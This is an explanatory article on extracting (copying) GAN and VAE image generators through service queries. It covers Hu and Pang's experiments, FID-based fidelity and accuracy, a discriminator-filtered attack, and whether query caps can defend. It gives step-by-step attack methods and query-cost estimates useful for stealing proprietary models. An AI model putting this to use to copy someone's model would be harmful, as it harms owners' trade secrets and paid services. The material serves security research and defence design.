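# Copying GAN and VAE image generators through queries, and limits on queries as a defence

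## How an image generator can be copied through its answers

Model extraction means building a working copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The copier never sees the model's code, weights or training data, but sends queries to a service and trains their own model on the answers. When the target model (the one being copied) is an image generator, each query returns one picture, and the copier trains the copy on those pictures. The obvious defence is a query cap, a limit on how many queries one account may make. Whether a cap can work depends on how many pictures a copy needs, which depends on how the copy's quality is judged.

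### Where the attack comes from

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, were the first to copy models from commercial prediction services through queries. They attacked Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning company, through their APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another). The models they copied were classifiers, which sort an input into one of several classes. Learning theorists had long studied how to recover a model from its labels alone, but commercial services in 2016 also returned a confidence value with each label, which was far more useful for copying the model.

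For logistic regression, a simple and popular classifier, the confidence p for an input x is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). The logarithm of p/(1 − p) is then w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknown weights w and β. A model with d input features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for them. Researchers tested such attacks on models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts. On Amazon, 650 queries over 70 seconds recovered a digit recogniser that agreed with the original on every input they tested. Copying two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. When confidence values were withheld, attacks using only labels still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

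Most research since then has still focused on classifiers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour and found that 47 attack image classifiers, while the rest are fairly scattered across other targets.

### Why copy a generator

The most obvious reason to copy an image generator is money. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud providers typically charge per query, and a provider may count on those charges to recover the cost of training. Someone who extracts the model pays for a fixed number of queries and then generates images for free. They can also open a rival service without the slow work of collecting a dataset. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current legislation protects models as trade secrets and that owners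 lose this protection once a model leaks, so the law may not help them much.

A copied generator can also be trained further to make other kinds of picture. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, copied a generator of bedroom pictures and then trained the copy on kitchens and classrooms. It did better at both than a model trained from scratch. Without further training, a copy makes only the kind of picture the target makes, which may not be what the copier wants. Hu and Pang also worry that a copy that comes close enough to the target's training data reveals something about a dataset the owner may have meant to keep private.

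### How the two kinds of generator learn

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

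Training alternates between the two. The discriminator's step takes a batch of real images x and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D to raise

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

which is highest when D assigns 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. The generator's step draws fresh codes and adjusts G to lower log(1 − D(G(z))), in other words to get its images past the discriminator. Early on, this second loss is nearly useless. If D gives a crude fake a score of 0.01, the loss is almost flat there and G learns next to nothing from it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had G maximise log D(G(z)) instead. That objective has the same end point, and at a score of 0.01 its gradient is 99 times as strong.

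For a fixed generator, the optimal discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of image x under the training data and the generator. If both networks had unlimited capacity and the discriminator were always optimal, the generator's distribution would converge to that of the training data, and the discriminator would output ½ for every image. Real networks don't reach this point, so a target generator's images contain its own errors.

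The same adversarial training can copy a target generator if its images replace the real ones in the training data. Ideally, the copy learns the target's distribution, including its errors. Hu and Pang's basic attack uses only this method. They argue that it should be easier than learning from photographs, because the target is a deterministic function and much simpler than the world the photographs came from.

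A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns without an opponent. In the design of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, an encoder maps an image x to a distribution over latent codes, given by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The training program draws a code as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard random noise. Writing the draw this way lets the error signal travel back through it to the encoder. A decoder then turns z into a reconstruction of x. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, who use a VAE to monitor queries to classifiers, write the standard loss compactly:

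loss = latent term + ρ × reconstruction term

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, weighted by ρ. The latent term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, usually the standard normal distribution. For one number in the code it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero at μ = 0, σ = 1 and about 0.82 at μ = 1, σ = 0.5. This term discourages the model from giving images arbitrary, widely separated codes and pulls the codes of the training images toward the prior. After training, one can therefore generate a plausible new image without the encoder by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it.

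Most general image generation now uses diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise over many rounds. GANs are still used where speed matters, because they generate an image in a single pass. Many diffusion systems also use a VAE decoder for their last step.

### What the service lets a stranger see

A service built on a GAN runs only the generator, and developers usually discard the discriminator after training. A service built on a VAE needs only the decoder to make new images. The data a copier can collect depends on which queries the service accepts.

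Some services return random images on request. The service draws the latent code itself and doesn't reveal it, so the copier gets a set of images without their codes. A batch of sample images that the owner has published would be just as useful to the copier, and Hu and Pang treat the two cases as the same.

Other services accept a latent code from the user and return the image for it. The copier therefore knows which code produced each image and can choose the codes, including many close together. In principle, they could train a copy directly on these pairs of codes and images, but Hu and Pang trained theirs on the images alone.

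In the remaining case, the user uploads an image and the service returns a changed version, such as a photo redrawn as a cartoon. The service runs an image translation model, often a GAN whose generator takes an image instead of a latent code. The copier needs a supply of photos to upload, but gets matched before-and-after pairs. A VAE could also be used this way. The service would pass each upload through the encoder and decoder and return the reconstruction, which would expose the behaviour of both.

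Uploading pictures is the arrangement most like querying a classifier. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, a classifier may return a label, a probability for each class, or a map of the image regions that most influenced the result. Each of these describes an input the attacker knows. When a generator returns a random image on request, the attacker doesn't know the input, so there is no equation to solve as there was for logistic regression. The image contains many numbers (12,288 for a 64 × 64 colour picture), but statistically it is a single draw from the target's distribution. To copy the generator, the attacker must therefore collect enough samples to learn the shape of that distribution.

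### Judging a copy: fidelity, accuracy and FID

For a copied classifier, the tests are simple proportions over a set of inputs. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, mistakes included. Neither carries over to a generator of random images, because no particular picture is the correct answer to a request for any picture. Hu and Pang therefore redefined both as distances between whole distributions:

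- Fidelity is the distance between the copy's outputs and the target's outputs.
- Accuracy is the distance between the copy's outputs and the target's training data.

Lower values are better for both measures, even though higher fidelity and accuracy would normally be better. The copier can estimate fidelity from pictures already collected. Measuring accuracy requires the target's training data, which the copier normally lacks, so accuracy figures come from researchers who trained the target themselves or had its dataset.

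The distance in question is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. One passes every image in both sets through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify the photographs of a large labelled collection called ImageNet, and reads off 2,048 numbers, or features, from a late layer. Each set then has a mean vector m and a covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

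FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the features follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves), this is exactly the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of the least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. Heusel and colleagues checked it by damaging face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily with the damage.

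With one feature instead of 2,048, the formula simplifies to (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Suppose the feature is brightness. The training photos have mean 4 and standard deviation 3, the target's outputs have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the copy's outputs have mean 6 and standard deviation 2.

| Comparison | Calculation | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Target against training data | (5 − 4)² + (2 − 3)² | 2 |
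| Copy against target (fidelity) | (6 − 5)² + (2 − 2)² | 1 |
| Copy against training data (accuracy) | (6 − 4)² + (2 − 3)² | 5 |

The copy is closer to the target than the target is to its data, but it is still well away from the data because its error in the mean is in the same direction as the target's. A copy with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 would have the same fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 1, better than the target itself. A close copy of a good generator must itself be fairly good, because square roots of FIDs behave like ordinary distances. The root of the accuracy can therefore never exceed the root of the fidelity plus the root of the target's own FID, which limits the accuracy here to at most 5.8.

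FID also increases when a copy's images have too little variety. A copy with the target's mean of 5 but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a fidelity of 2.25, worse than the copy that was too bright. FID cannot detect differences that leave means and covariances unchanged, so a fidelity of zero would not prove that two generators are the same. It also does not measure whether the copy and target return the same picture for the same code.

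### Why FID values from different papers do not compare

The same FID can mean different things on different datasets. Researchers all compute it from the same features, but some collections of images vary far more than others, and some are harder to learn. Heusel and colleagues trained the same GAN design with the same method and got an FID of 12.5 on celebrity faces, 36.9 on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of animals and vehicles) and 57.5 on bedrooms.

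Resolution affects the FID because Inception-v3, the scoring network, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. Software has to enlarge a 64-pixel image nearly fivefold and shrink a 1,024-pixel one by more than a factor of three. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two widely used FID programs shrink images without the smoothing that prevents jagged artefacts, and that the two give different results. They also found that when the training images were JPEGs, compressing the generated images too could improve the FID with no change to the generator. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that two popular software libraries supply Inception-v3 with different weights, which is enough to change the FID.

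The subtlest problem is that small samples inflate FID. Two batches of pictures from the same generator have a true distance of zero, but their means differ slightly by chance, and a squared difference is never negative, so the estimate comes out above zero. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian features the worst-case inflation grows as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. For 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million, which is far larger than the customary 50,000 images. The paper cites an earlier constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

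Using the same sample size for every model does not remove this inflation. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it depends on the model, so one generator can score better than another merely because its bias is smaller. They propose computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. Chen and colleagues describe the simplest version, which splits the images into one third and two thirds, doubles the estimate from the larger part and subtracts the estimate from the smaller, so that the leading error cancels.

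It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared generated images with 50,000 ImageNet training images, whereas most papers use all 1.3 million. This gave most models slightly higher FIDs but did not change their ranking. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) computes FID on 10,000 images, and notes that VAE researchers customarily report two values, one for reconstructions of existing images and one for newly generated images. Only the value for new images can be compared with a GAN's FID.

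The number of images used for scoring is separate from the number of queries used for copying, although both are 50,000 in Hu and Pang's main experiments. A copy trained on 10,000 images might, for example, be scored on 50,000 new ones. Fidelity values are safest to compare within a single paper, between copies of the same target scored in the same way. Even then, a difference of a few tenths is weak evidence that one copy is better.

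## Three GANs copied from 50,000 generated images each

Hu and Pang carried out the first systematic study of extraction attacks on GANs. They copied generators of three designs, training the PGGAN and SNGAN targets themselves and downloading a pretrained StyleGAN. In every case the copier had 50,000 images generated by the target, and in the basic attack it had nothing else.

### The targets

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced the progressive GAN, or PGGAN. Its generator and discriminator start with images of 4 × 4 pixels. Training then adds layers that repeatedly double the resolution, up to 1,024 × 1,024, so the networks learn the broad layout of a face before its details. Karras and colleagues often got comparable quality two to six times faster than by training at full resolution throughout.

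SNGAN, short for spectral normalization GAN, instead steadies training by limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change when the image changes slightly. The two designs also use different loss functions, and PGGAN's latent codes have 512 numbers while SNGAN's have 256. Hu and Pang chose them partly for these differences, because a copier who doesn't know the target's design may well pick a different one.

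They trained each design on two public datasets, CelebA (202,599 photos of celebrities' faces) and LSUN-Church (126,277 photos of churches), which made four targets. They first shrank every photo to 64 × 64 pixels. A full-size PGGAN face has 256 times as many pixels, so these four targets are at the easy end of image generation.

### The basic attack, step by step

The copier needs no knowledge of the target's architecture, its latent codes or its training data. The attack has four steps:

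1. Collect 50,000 of the target's images.
2. Choose a GAN design for the copy. Hu and Pang tried both PGGAN and SNGAN against every target.
3. Train that GAN from scratch, with the collected images in the place where photographs would normally go. They mostly kept the settings that each design's inventors had suggested.
4. Measure fidelity during training, and keep the version of the copy that scores best.

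A copier normally can't measure accuracy, so Hu and Pang report the accuracy of the version with the best fidelity, which is the one a real attacker would have kept.

The table below gives the results for all eight pairs. Lower values are better, and the third column gives the target's distance from its training data.

| Target | Dataset | Target's own FID | Copy | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
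| PGGAN | CelebA | 3.40 | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | CelebA | 3.40 | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| PGGAN | LSUN-Church | 5.88 | PGGAN | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| PGGAN | LSUN-Church | 5.88 | SNGAN | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| SNGAN | CelebA | 7.60 | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | CelebA | 7.60 | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| SNGAN | LSUN-Church | 12.72 | PGGAN | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | LSUN-Church | 12.72 | SNGAN | 8.76 | 30.04 |

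Hu and Pang call the fidelity of 1.02 a perfect extraction. They base their standard for an excellent score on StyleGAN's FID of 2.65 on bedrooms, the lowest they knew of on that dataset, but FIDs on bedrooms and faces aren't comparable. The target's own FID is a better standard. The PGGAN copy has an FID of 1.02 against its target, while the target has an FID of 3.40 against the photographs it learned from, so copying added much less error than the original training had left. Small-sample inflation may account for some of the 1.02. The SNGAN copy of the same target did worse, since its FID of 4.49 is larger than the target's own.

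The copy's design mattered more than anything else in the table. For each of the four targets, the SNGAN copy's fidelity value was 3.6 to 4.4 times the PGGAN copy's, and lower is better. Matching the target's design did not help in itself. PGGAN copied the SNGAN face generator far better (1.39) than another SNGAN did (5.34). Hu and Pang write that the attack gets worse if the attacker fails to match the target's architecture and settings, but their table supports this only for PGGAN targets, where the matching design is also the stronger one. An owner therefore gains little by keeping the architecture secret, at least against a copier who has a better one.

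They also argue that SNGAN copying PGGAN is the most common case in practice, because attackers usually have weaker models than their targets. This seems doubtful, since Karras and colleagues published PGGAN's code and anyone with enough computing power could train one. Training does take substantial computing power, though. Their face generator at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels took four days on eight high-end graphics processors. But an attacker who copies a model still has to train the copy.

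The target's quality limits how accurate even a faithful copy can be. A PGGAN copy of the PGGAN face generator had an accuracy of 4.93, against 9.57 for a PGGAN copy of the SNGAN one, though both had a fidelity below 1.4. The second copy was less accurate because it reproduced a worse generator, including its mistakes, almost as faithfully.

Copies made from fewer images were worse, and in 2021 Hu and Pang considered it relatively safe for an owner to release few images or restrict queries. Hu's 2023 dissertation, *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models*, includes the same experiments but concludes that preventing extraction of GANs is difficult, and that proving who owns a copied model may deter attackers instead.

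### Guessing the wrong latent distribution

When a service accepts latent codes from the user, the copier has to choose a distribution to draw them from, and may not know which one the target was trained with. Hu and Pang tested two choices on the PGGAN face generator, which was trained with codes from a standard normal distribution. They queried it with codes from that distribution in one test, and with codes whose numbers were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in the other.

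| Copy | Codes used for the queries | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | Normal (correct) | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | Uniform (wrong) | 0.98 | 4.85 |
| SNGAN | Normal (correct) | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN | Uniform (wrong) | 4.29 | 9.16 |

The wrong guess did not hurt the results. They were slightly better, but differences this small are probably due to chance, and the study doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs.

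Hu and Pang don't explain the result, but PGGAN's design may. Karras and colleagues treat each latent code as a point on a 512-dimensional sphere, so only its direction matters. A code drawn from a normal distribution has a typical length of √512, or about 22.6, and one drawn from a uniform distribution has a typical length of √(512/3), or about 13.1. Rescaling both to the same length removes that difference. Their individual numbers are still distributed differently, but this difference mostly disappears when the generator's first layer adds up hundreds of them with different weights.

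If this is right, the result may not hold for a generator that doesn't rescale its codes. Shorter codes could then give less varied pictures, and the copy's pictures would be less varied too. Hu and Pang tried only one target.

### Why a copy is further from the real data than its target

In all eight rows of the main table, the copy's accuracy is worse than the target's FID. The earlier brightness example showed that this is not mathematically necessary. To find out why it happens, Hu and Pang looked at which kinds of picture each model makes.

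They ran the CelebA training photos through Inception-v3, the network behind FID, and sorted the resulting feature vectors into 30 clusters of similar images. They then generated 50,000 images from the target and from each copy, and measured the share that fell into each cluster. Clusters that were large in the training data tended to be larger in the target's output and even larger in the copy's, while small clusters shrank at each step. The target had over-learned the common features of the training data and partly lost the rare ones, and the copy did the same with the features of the target's output.

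This fits Karras and colleagues' observation that GANs tend to capture only part of the variation in their training data. A copier trains a GAN on images generated by another GAN, which already lack some of the original data's variety, and the copy loses more.

Hu and Pang put a number on the drift with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares two lists of shares P and Q. If M is the average of the two lists, then

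JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over the clusters. It is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose, to get a feel for the scale, that 10% of the training photos show people in hats and that the target draws hats on only 5% of its faces. With just these two groups, hats and no hats, and natural logarithms, the divergence is 4.6 thousandths. If a copy halved the share again, to 2.5%, its divergence from the training photos would be 12.8 thousandths.

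The measured values for the face generators, also in thousandths, are of the same order:

| Target | Target to training data | Copy | Copy to target | Copy to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 4.14 | PGGAN | 1.83 | 9.10 |
| PGGAN | 4.14 | SNGAN | 5.88 | 15.95 |
| SNGAN | 16.36 | PGGAN | 1.60 | 18.56 |
| SNGAN | 16.36 | SNGAN | 8.90 | 34.12 |

The FIDs in the main table point the same way. FID is a squared distance, so if the copy's new errors had nothing to do with the target's, the two FIDs would roughly add, like the squares on the short sides of a right-angled triangle. In seven of the eight rows the copy's accuracy is worse than that sum. For SNGAN copying SNGAN on churches, the sum is 12.72 + 8.76 = 21.48 and the accuracy is 30.04. The copy's errors are partly the target's errors taken further. (The exception is PGGAN copying SNGAN on churches, at 14.56 against a sum of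 14.93.)

This is a little reassuring for an owner, because a copy is worse than the original, and a copy of a copy would presumably be worse again. But the loss can be small when the copier uses a strong design. The change from 3.40 to 4.93 on tiny face images might be hard to see by eye, and the first things lost are rare kinds of image that a buyer may never ask for.

### Copying StyleGAN, and reusing the copy

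The four targets so far were small generators that the researchers had trained for the purpose. Hu and Pang also attacked a much stronger one, a published StyleGAN. StyleGAN is a successor to PGGAN that borrows ideas from style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. The model they attacked was trained on 3,033,042 bedroom photos, produced 256 × 256 pixel images, and had an FID of 2.65.

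The copier again took 50,000 images, about one for every 60 photos in the target's training set, and trained a PGGAN on them. The copy reached a fidelity of 4.12 and an accuracy of 6.97. This is probably the study's most informative result for a real service, because the target was a leading model of its time that someone else had trained, the images were a more useful size, and the copier used an older design than the target's.

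The StyleGAN copy is also weaker than the best ones above. Its fidelity of 4.12 is larger than the target's own FID of 2.65, so copying added more error than the original training had left. Hu and Pang didn't try another design against StyleGAN. We can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the older design, the larger pictures, or having only 50,000 examples of a subject as varied as bedrooms.

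Hu and Pang then used the copy's weights as the starting point for training on photos of other types of room, a method known as transfer learning. One experiment used 50,000 kitchen photos, picked at random from a set of 2.2 million to imitate a copier with limited data. The other used a full set of 168,103 classroom photos. For comparison, they also trained the same PGGAN design on the same photos from random starting weights.

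| New subject | Photos | FID from random weights | FID from the copied bedroom generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50,000 | 8.83 | 7.59 |
| Classrooms | 168,103 | 20.34 | 16.47 |

Starting from the copied model lowered the FID by 14% for kitchens and 19% for classrooms, and it stayed ahead throughout the plotted part of training. The classroom score was the best yet reported for a PGGAN on that dataset. The comparison figure of 20.34 looks fair, since Karras and colleagues got 20.36 with the same design.

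Hu and Pang compared the copied generator only with random weights, the weakest starting point available to a copier. Someone who wants to generate classrooms could also start from published weights or from a generator trained on public photos of bedrooms, and Hu and Pang tested neither. Their results show that a copied generator is useful for making other kinds of picture, but not that it works better than these legal alternatives. The case for copying would be strongest where the target's subject is rare and no public dataset covers it, as with some medical images.

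### Aiming past the target at its training data

The basic attack also copies the target's errors, so further queries bring the copy closer to the target's training photographs only slowly. Hu and Pang therefore designed a second attack that aims at the training data itself. In this version, the attacker can query the generator and also has the target's discriminator and 10% of the real training images, or 20,259 photos for CelebA.

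The discriminator is useful to the attacker because it has learned to detect the generator's errors. The attacker can use it to discard many of the target's bad images and keep a set that looks more like the real data. The copy then trains on this filtered set. Once training has stabilised, the attacker adds the real photos and trains further.

**From discriminator to density ratio.** The filter rests on the formula for the optimal discriminator given earlier,

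D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data stands for the training data and p_g for the generator. Subtracting from 1 gives

1 − D(x) = p_g(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

and when one divides the first line by the second, the denominators cancel:

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_data(x) / p_g(x)

The attacker can use this ratio, r(x), to tell how much more common an image is in the real data than in the generator's output, without knowing either probability. Several methods for improving a GAN's samples use r(x), including the one in *Reparameterized Sampling for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021).

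In the hat example, 10% of real faces and 5% of generated ones wear hats. If the discriminator looked only at hats, it would give a face with a hat D = 0.10/0.15 = 0.667, so r = 2, which means hats are twice as common in the real data as in the generator's output. A bare head would get D = 0.90/1.85 = 0.486, so r = 0.947, because bare heads are slightly too common in the output.

**One accept-or-reject step.** Hu and Pang took their filter from Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, who had invented it so that owners could get better pictures from their own GANs. It applies the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that one can't sample directly. The attacker holds a current image x, draws a candidate x′ from the generator, and replaces x by x′ with probability

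min(1, r(x′) / r(x))

Suppose the current image shows a hat and the candidate shows a bare head. The probability of accepting the candidate is 0.947/2 = 0.474. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below 0.474, so it would keep the hat after a draw of 0.61 and switch to the bare head after a draw of 0.30. If the current image shows a bare head and the candidate shows a hat, the ratio is above 1 and the program always accepts.

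Repeating this step raises the share of hats from the generator's 5% to the 10% found in the real data. If many such chains run side by side and 10% of them have a hat, the next step leaves that share unchanged. Of the chains without a hat, 5% draw one and accept it, which moves 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of all chains to hats. Of the chains with a hat, 95% draw a bare head and accept it with probability 0.474, which moves 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.474 = 4.5% of all chains back.

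The same holds for any pair of images. The flow from x to x′ is

p_data(x) · p_g(x′) · min(1, r(x′)/r(x)) = min( p_data(x) p_g(x′), p_data(x′) p_g(x) )

and the right-hand side doesn't change when x and x′ swap places. With a perfect discriminator, chains that start with the real distribution keep it. For this reason Turner and colleagues start each chain from a real photo. After a fixed number of steps, the program saves the current image. If it is still the photo, Hu and Pang's version saves nothing and starts again, so that no real photo slips into the filtered set.

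The derivation needs D to be a true probability, but real discriminators don't output one. The discriminators in Hu and Pang's PGGAN and SNGAN targets output unbounded scores. Turner and colleagues examined a discriminator that does output probabilities and found them badly inaccurate. Their test statistic should have stayed between about −3.35 and 3.35 over 60 rounds of training, but it ranged from −77.57 to 48.98. To correct this, they fitted a small extra model on equal numbers of real and generated images to convert the discriminator's output into a probability. After this correction, the statistic ranged from −2.91 to 3.60.

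This is the main use of the attacker's 10% of real images. Hu and Pang fit the extra model by logistic regression. Their attacker has images from the discriminator's training set, whereas Turner and colleagues use real images held out from training. Hu and Pang don't discuss whether this difference matters, but it could make the correction slightly wrong, because a discriminator may give more confident scores to photos it was trained on than to new ones of the same kind.

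### How much the filter helps

Hu and Pang illustrate the filter on a common toy problem in GAN research, in which the "images" are points in a plane. The real points form 25 round clusters on a 5 × 5 grid, each a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a small GAN on these points and counted a generated point as good if it landed within 0.2 (four standard deviations) of a cluster's centre.

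| Points collected | Share that are good |
|---|---|
| 5,000, unfiltered | 94.36% |
| 10,000, unfiltered | 94.31% |
| 50,000, unfiltered | 94.15% |
| 50,000, filtered | 95.64% |

The small decline among the unfiltered sets could be due to chance. An attacker who asks for more points gets good and bad ones in about the same proportion. The filter removes about a quarter of the bad points and raises the share of good ones by 1.49 percentage points, which is too large a gain to be due to chance. By comparison, 99.97% of points drawn from the real clusters would be good.

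Turner and colleagues found a clearer benefit on large pictures. They filtered the output of a PGGAN that produced faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, using 800 steps per chain, and human labellers judged which faces were warped. In five of the 16 pairs sampled, only the unfiltered face was warped, and in none was only the filtered face warped.

*Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that such filters rely heavily on an optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee in practice. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) adds that filtering wastes many samples and can only select from what the generator already makes. For example, a filter can raise the share of images with hats from 5% to 10%, but it can't supply any if the target never draws hats.

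Training on filtered images had mixed results for copying. Hu and Pang report that it markedly improved accuracy when the target was an SNGAN, the weaker generator, which had more errors to remove. Adding the real photos improved accuracy further.

It is harder to say how much of this needed the discriminator. The published paper has no test of real photos without the filter, but an earlier version does: Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, which uses the words "fidelity" and "accuracy" the other way round. There the attacker trained a copy on 50,000 unfiltered images and then added real ones. In the terms used here, these were the accuracies on CelebA:

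| Target and copy | No real photos | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN copied by PGGAN | 4.93 | 4.54 | 4.15 | 3.78 |
| PGGAN copied by SNGAN | 9.29 | 8.16 | 7.02 | 6.59 |

With 30% of the real photos, the PGGAN copy came close to the target's own FID of 3.40, which even 90,000 queries had not achieved. The weakest pairing, SNGAN copying SNGAN, gained the most. Its accuracy improved from 17.32 to 11.04 with 10% of the real photos and to 7.89 with 30%, compared with 7.60 for the target itself.

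The same version compares the attacks by cluster shares. The values below are JS divergences from the training data, in thousandths, for PGGAN copies of PGGAN targets:

| | Faces | Churches |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 4.14 | 14.78 |
| Basic attack | 9.10 | 19.14 |
| Filtered images only | 8.17 | 19.89 |
| Unfiltered images, then 10% real photos | 8.21 | 16.95 |
| Filtered images, then 10% real photos | 7.53 | 18.65 |

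On faces, the filter and the real photos each helped by about the same amount, and together they helped more. On churches, the filter alone made the copy slightly worse than the basic attack did, and real photos without the filter gave the best result. Hu and Pang write that the full attack generally beat the one without the filter, judged by FID, but an attacker who already has real photos seems to gain little from the discriminator.

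Both versions of the study also leave out a comparison with a GAN trained only on real photos, using the same 30 per cent of CelebA. That is 60,780 photos, more than the 50,000 images taken from the target, and someone who owns them could train such a GAN without sending a query. Without knowing how good that GAN would be, one can't tell how much of the 3.78 comes from copying.

### What the stronger attack costs, and who could carry it out

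Hu and Pang compare the two attacks at 50,000 images each, but for the filtered attack this counts only the images the attacker keeps. Every candidate image comes from the target, so each one requires a query. They acknowledge that filtering takes more queries, but they don't say how many or give the length of their chains.

Turner and colleagues often use 640 steps per saved image, which comes to 32 million queries for 50,000 images. Most of their gains came within the first 100 steps, but stopping there would still take 5 million queries. They found that chains accept only 10% to 20% of candidates, depending on how well the discriminator separates real images from generated ones, so even an attacker who could keep every accepted image would need 250,000 to 500,000 queries. A query cap would therefore hinder this attack far more than the basic one.

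The attacker would also need the discriminator, which the service doesn't run and the owner may no longer have. An outsider would need a leak or a break-in to get it, and anyone who can take it from the owner's computers can probably take the generator too and wouldn't need to copy it. Research models are an exception, because their makers sometimes publish everything. Turner and colleagues filtered faces with networks that Karras and colleagues had put online, but that release also included the generator.

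Getting some of the real images is more plausible, because the owner may have gathered the training set from public websites or published part of it. Hu and Pang defend their assumptions by noting that much research on the security of machine learning makes similar ones. That is true, but researchers often make them to study the worst case. A customer who can only request pictures seems very unlikely to have access to the discriminator in particular.

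The basic attack assumes much less, and it may now assume too little about the copier's starting point. Hu and Pang's copier starts from random weights and has to learn what a face is from the target's images. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) studies the same threat against text-to-image services. Its attacker fine-tunes a public pretrained model on prompts paired with the images that the service returned. That model can already generate images, so it only has to learn what is particular to the target, which in that paper is a visual style. The kitchen and classroom experiments above showed that a related starting point helps a GAN too. Hu and Pang chose 50,000 images for a copier who starts from nothing, and one who starts with a similar generator might manage with fewer.

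## Style-transfer and super-resolution GANs copied, with 125 people as judges

Hu and Pang copied generators that turn random codes into pictures. *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (Szyller, Duddu and colleagues, 2021) describes the first attack on image translation models, which take a user's picture and return a changed version. The researchers copied three models. One repaints landscape photos in the style of Claude Monet, one turns selfies into anime characters, and one enlarges small photos to four times their width and height, filling in the missing detail (super-resolution).

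Szyller and colleagues assume the copier knows what the service does, but not the target's design or training data. For the two style tasks, they assume the owner also keeps examples of the style secret, so the copier has none. The copier wants to run a service of comparable quality and doesn't need an exact replica.

### Each query supplies a matched pair

The owner of a Monet model has a harder training problem than the copier. Ideally, the owner would train the model on pairs, each with a photo of a scene and Monet's painting of the same scene, but nobody has a collection like that. The owner instead has to train it on a set of photos and a separate set of paintings.

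CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced, is a method for exactly this situation. A generator G turns photos into paintings, and a discriminator compares its output with real paintings. That alone isn't enough. If G turned a photo of a harbour into a convincing Monet of a haystack, the discriminator would have no objection, since it only checks whether the result looks like a Monet. CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator, F, to turn paintings back into photos (with its own discriminator), and adds a penalty when the round trip doesn't return the original picture:

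cycle loss = ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a photo, y is a painting, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. If G had removed the harbour, it would be hard to recover using F.

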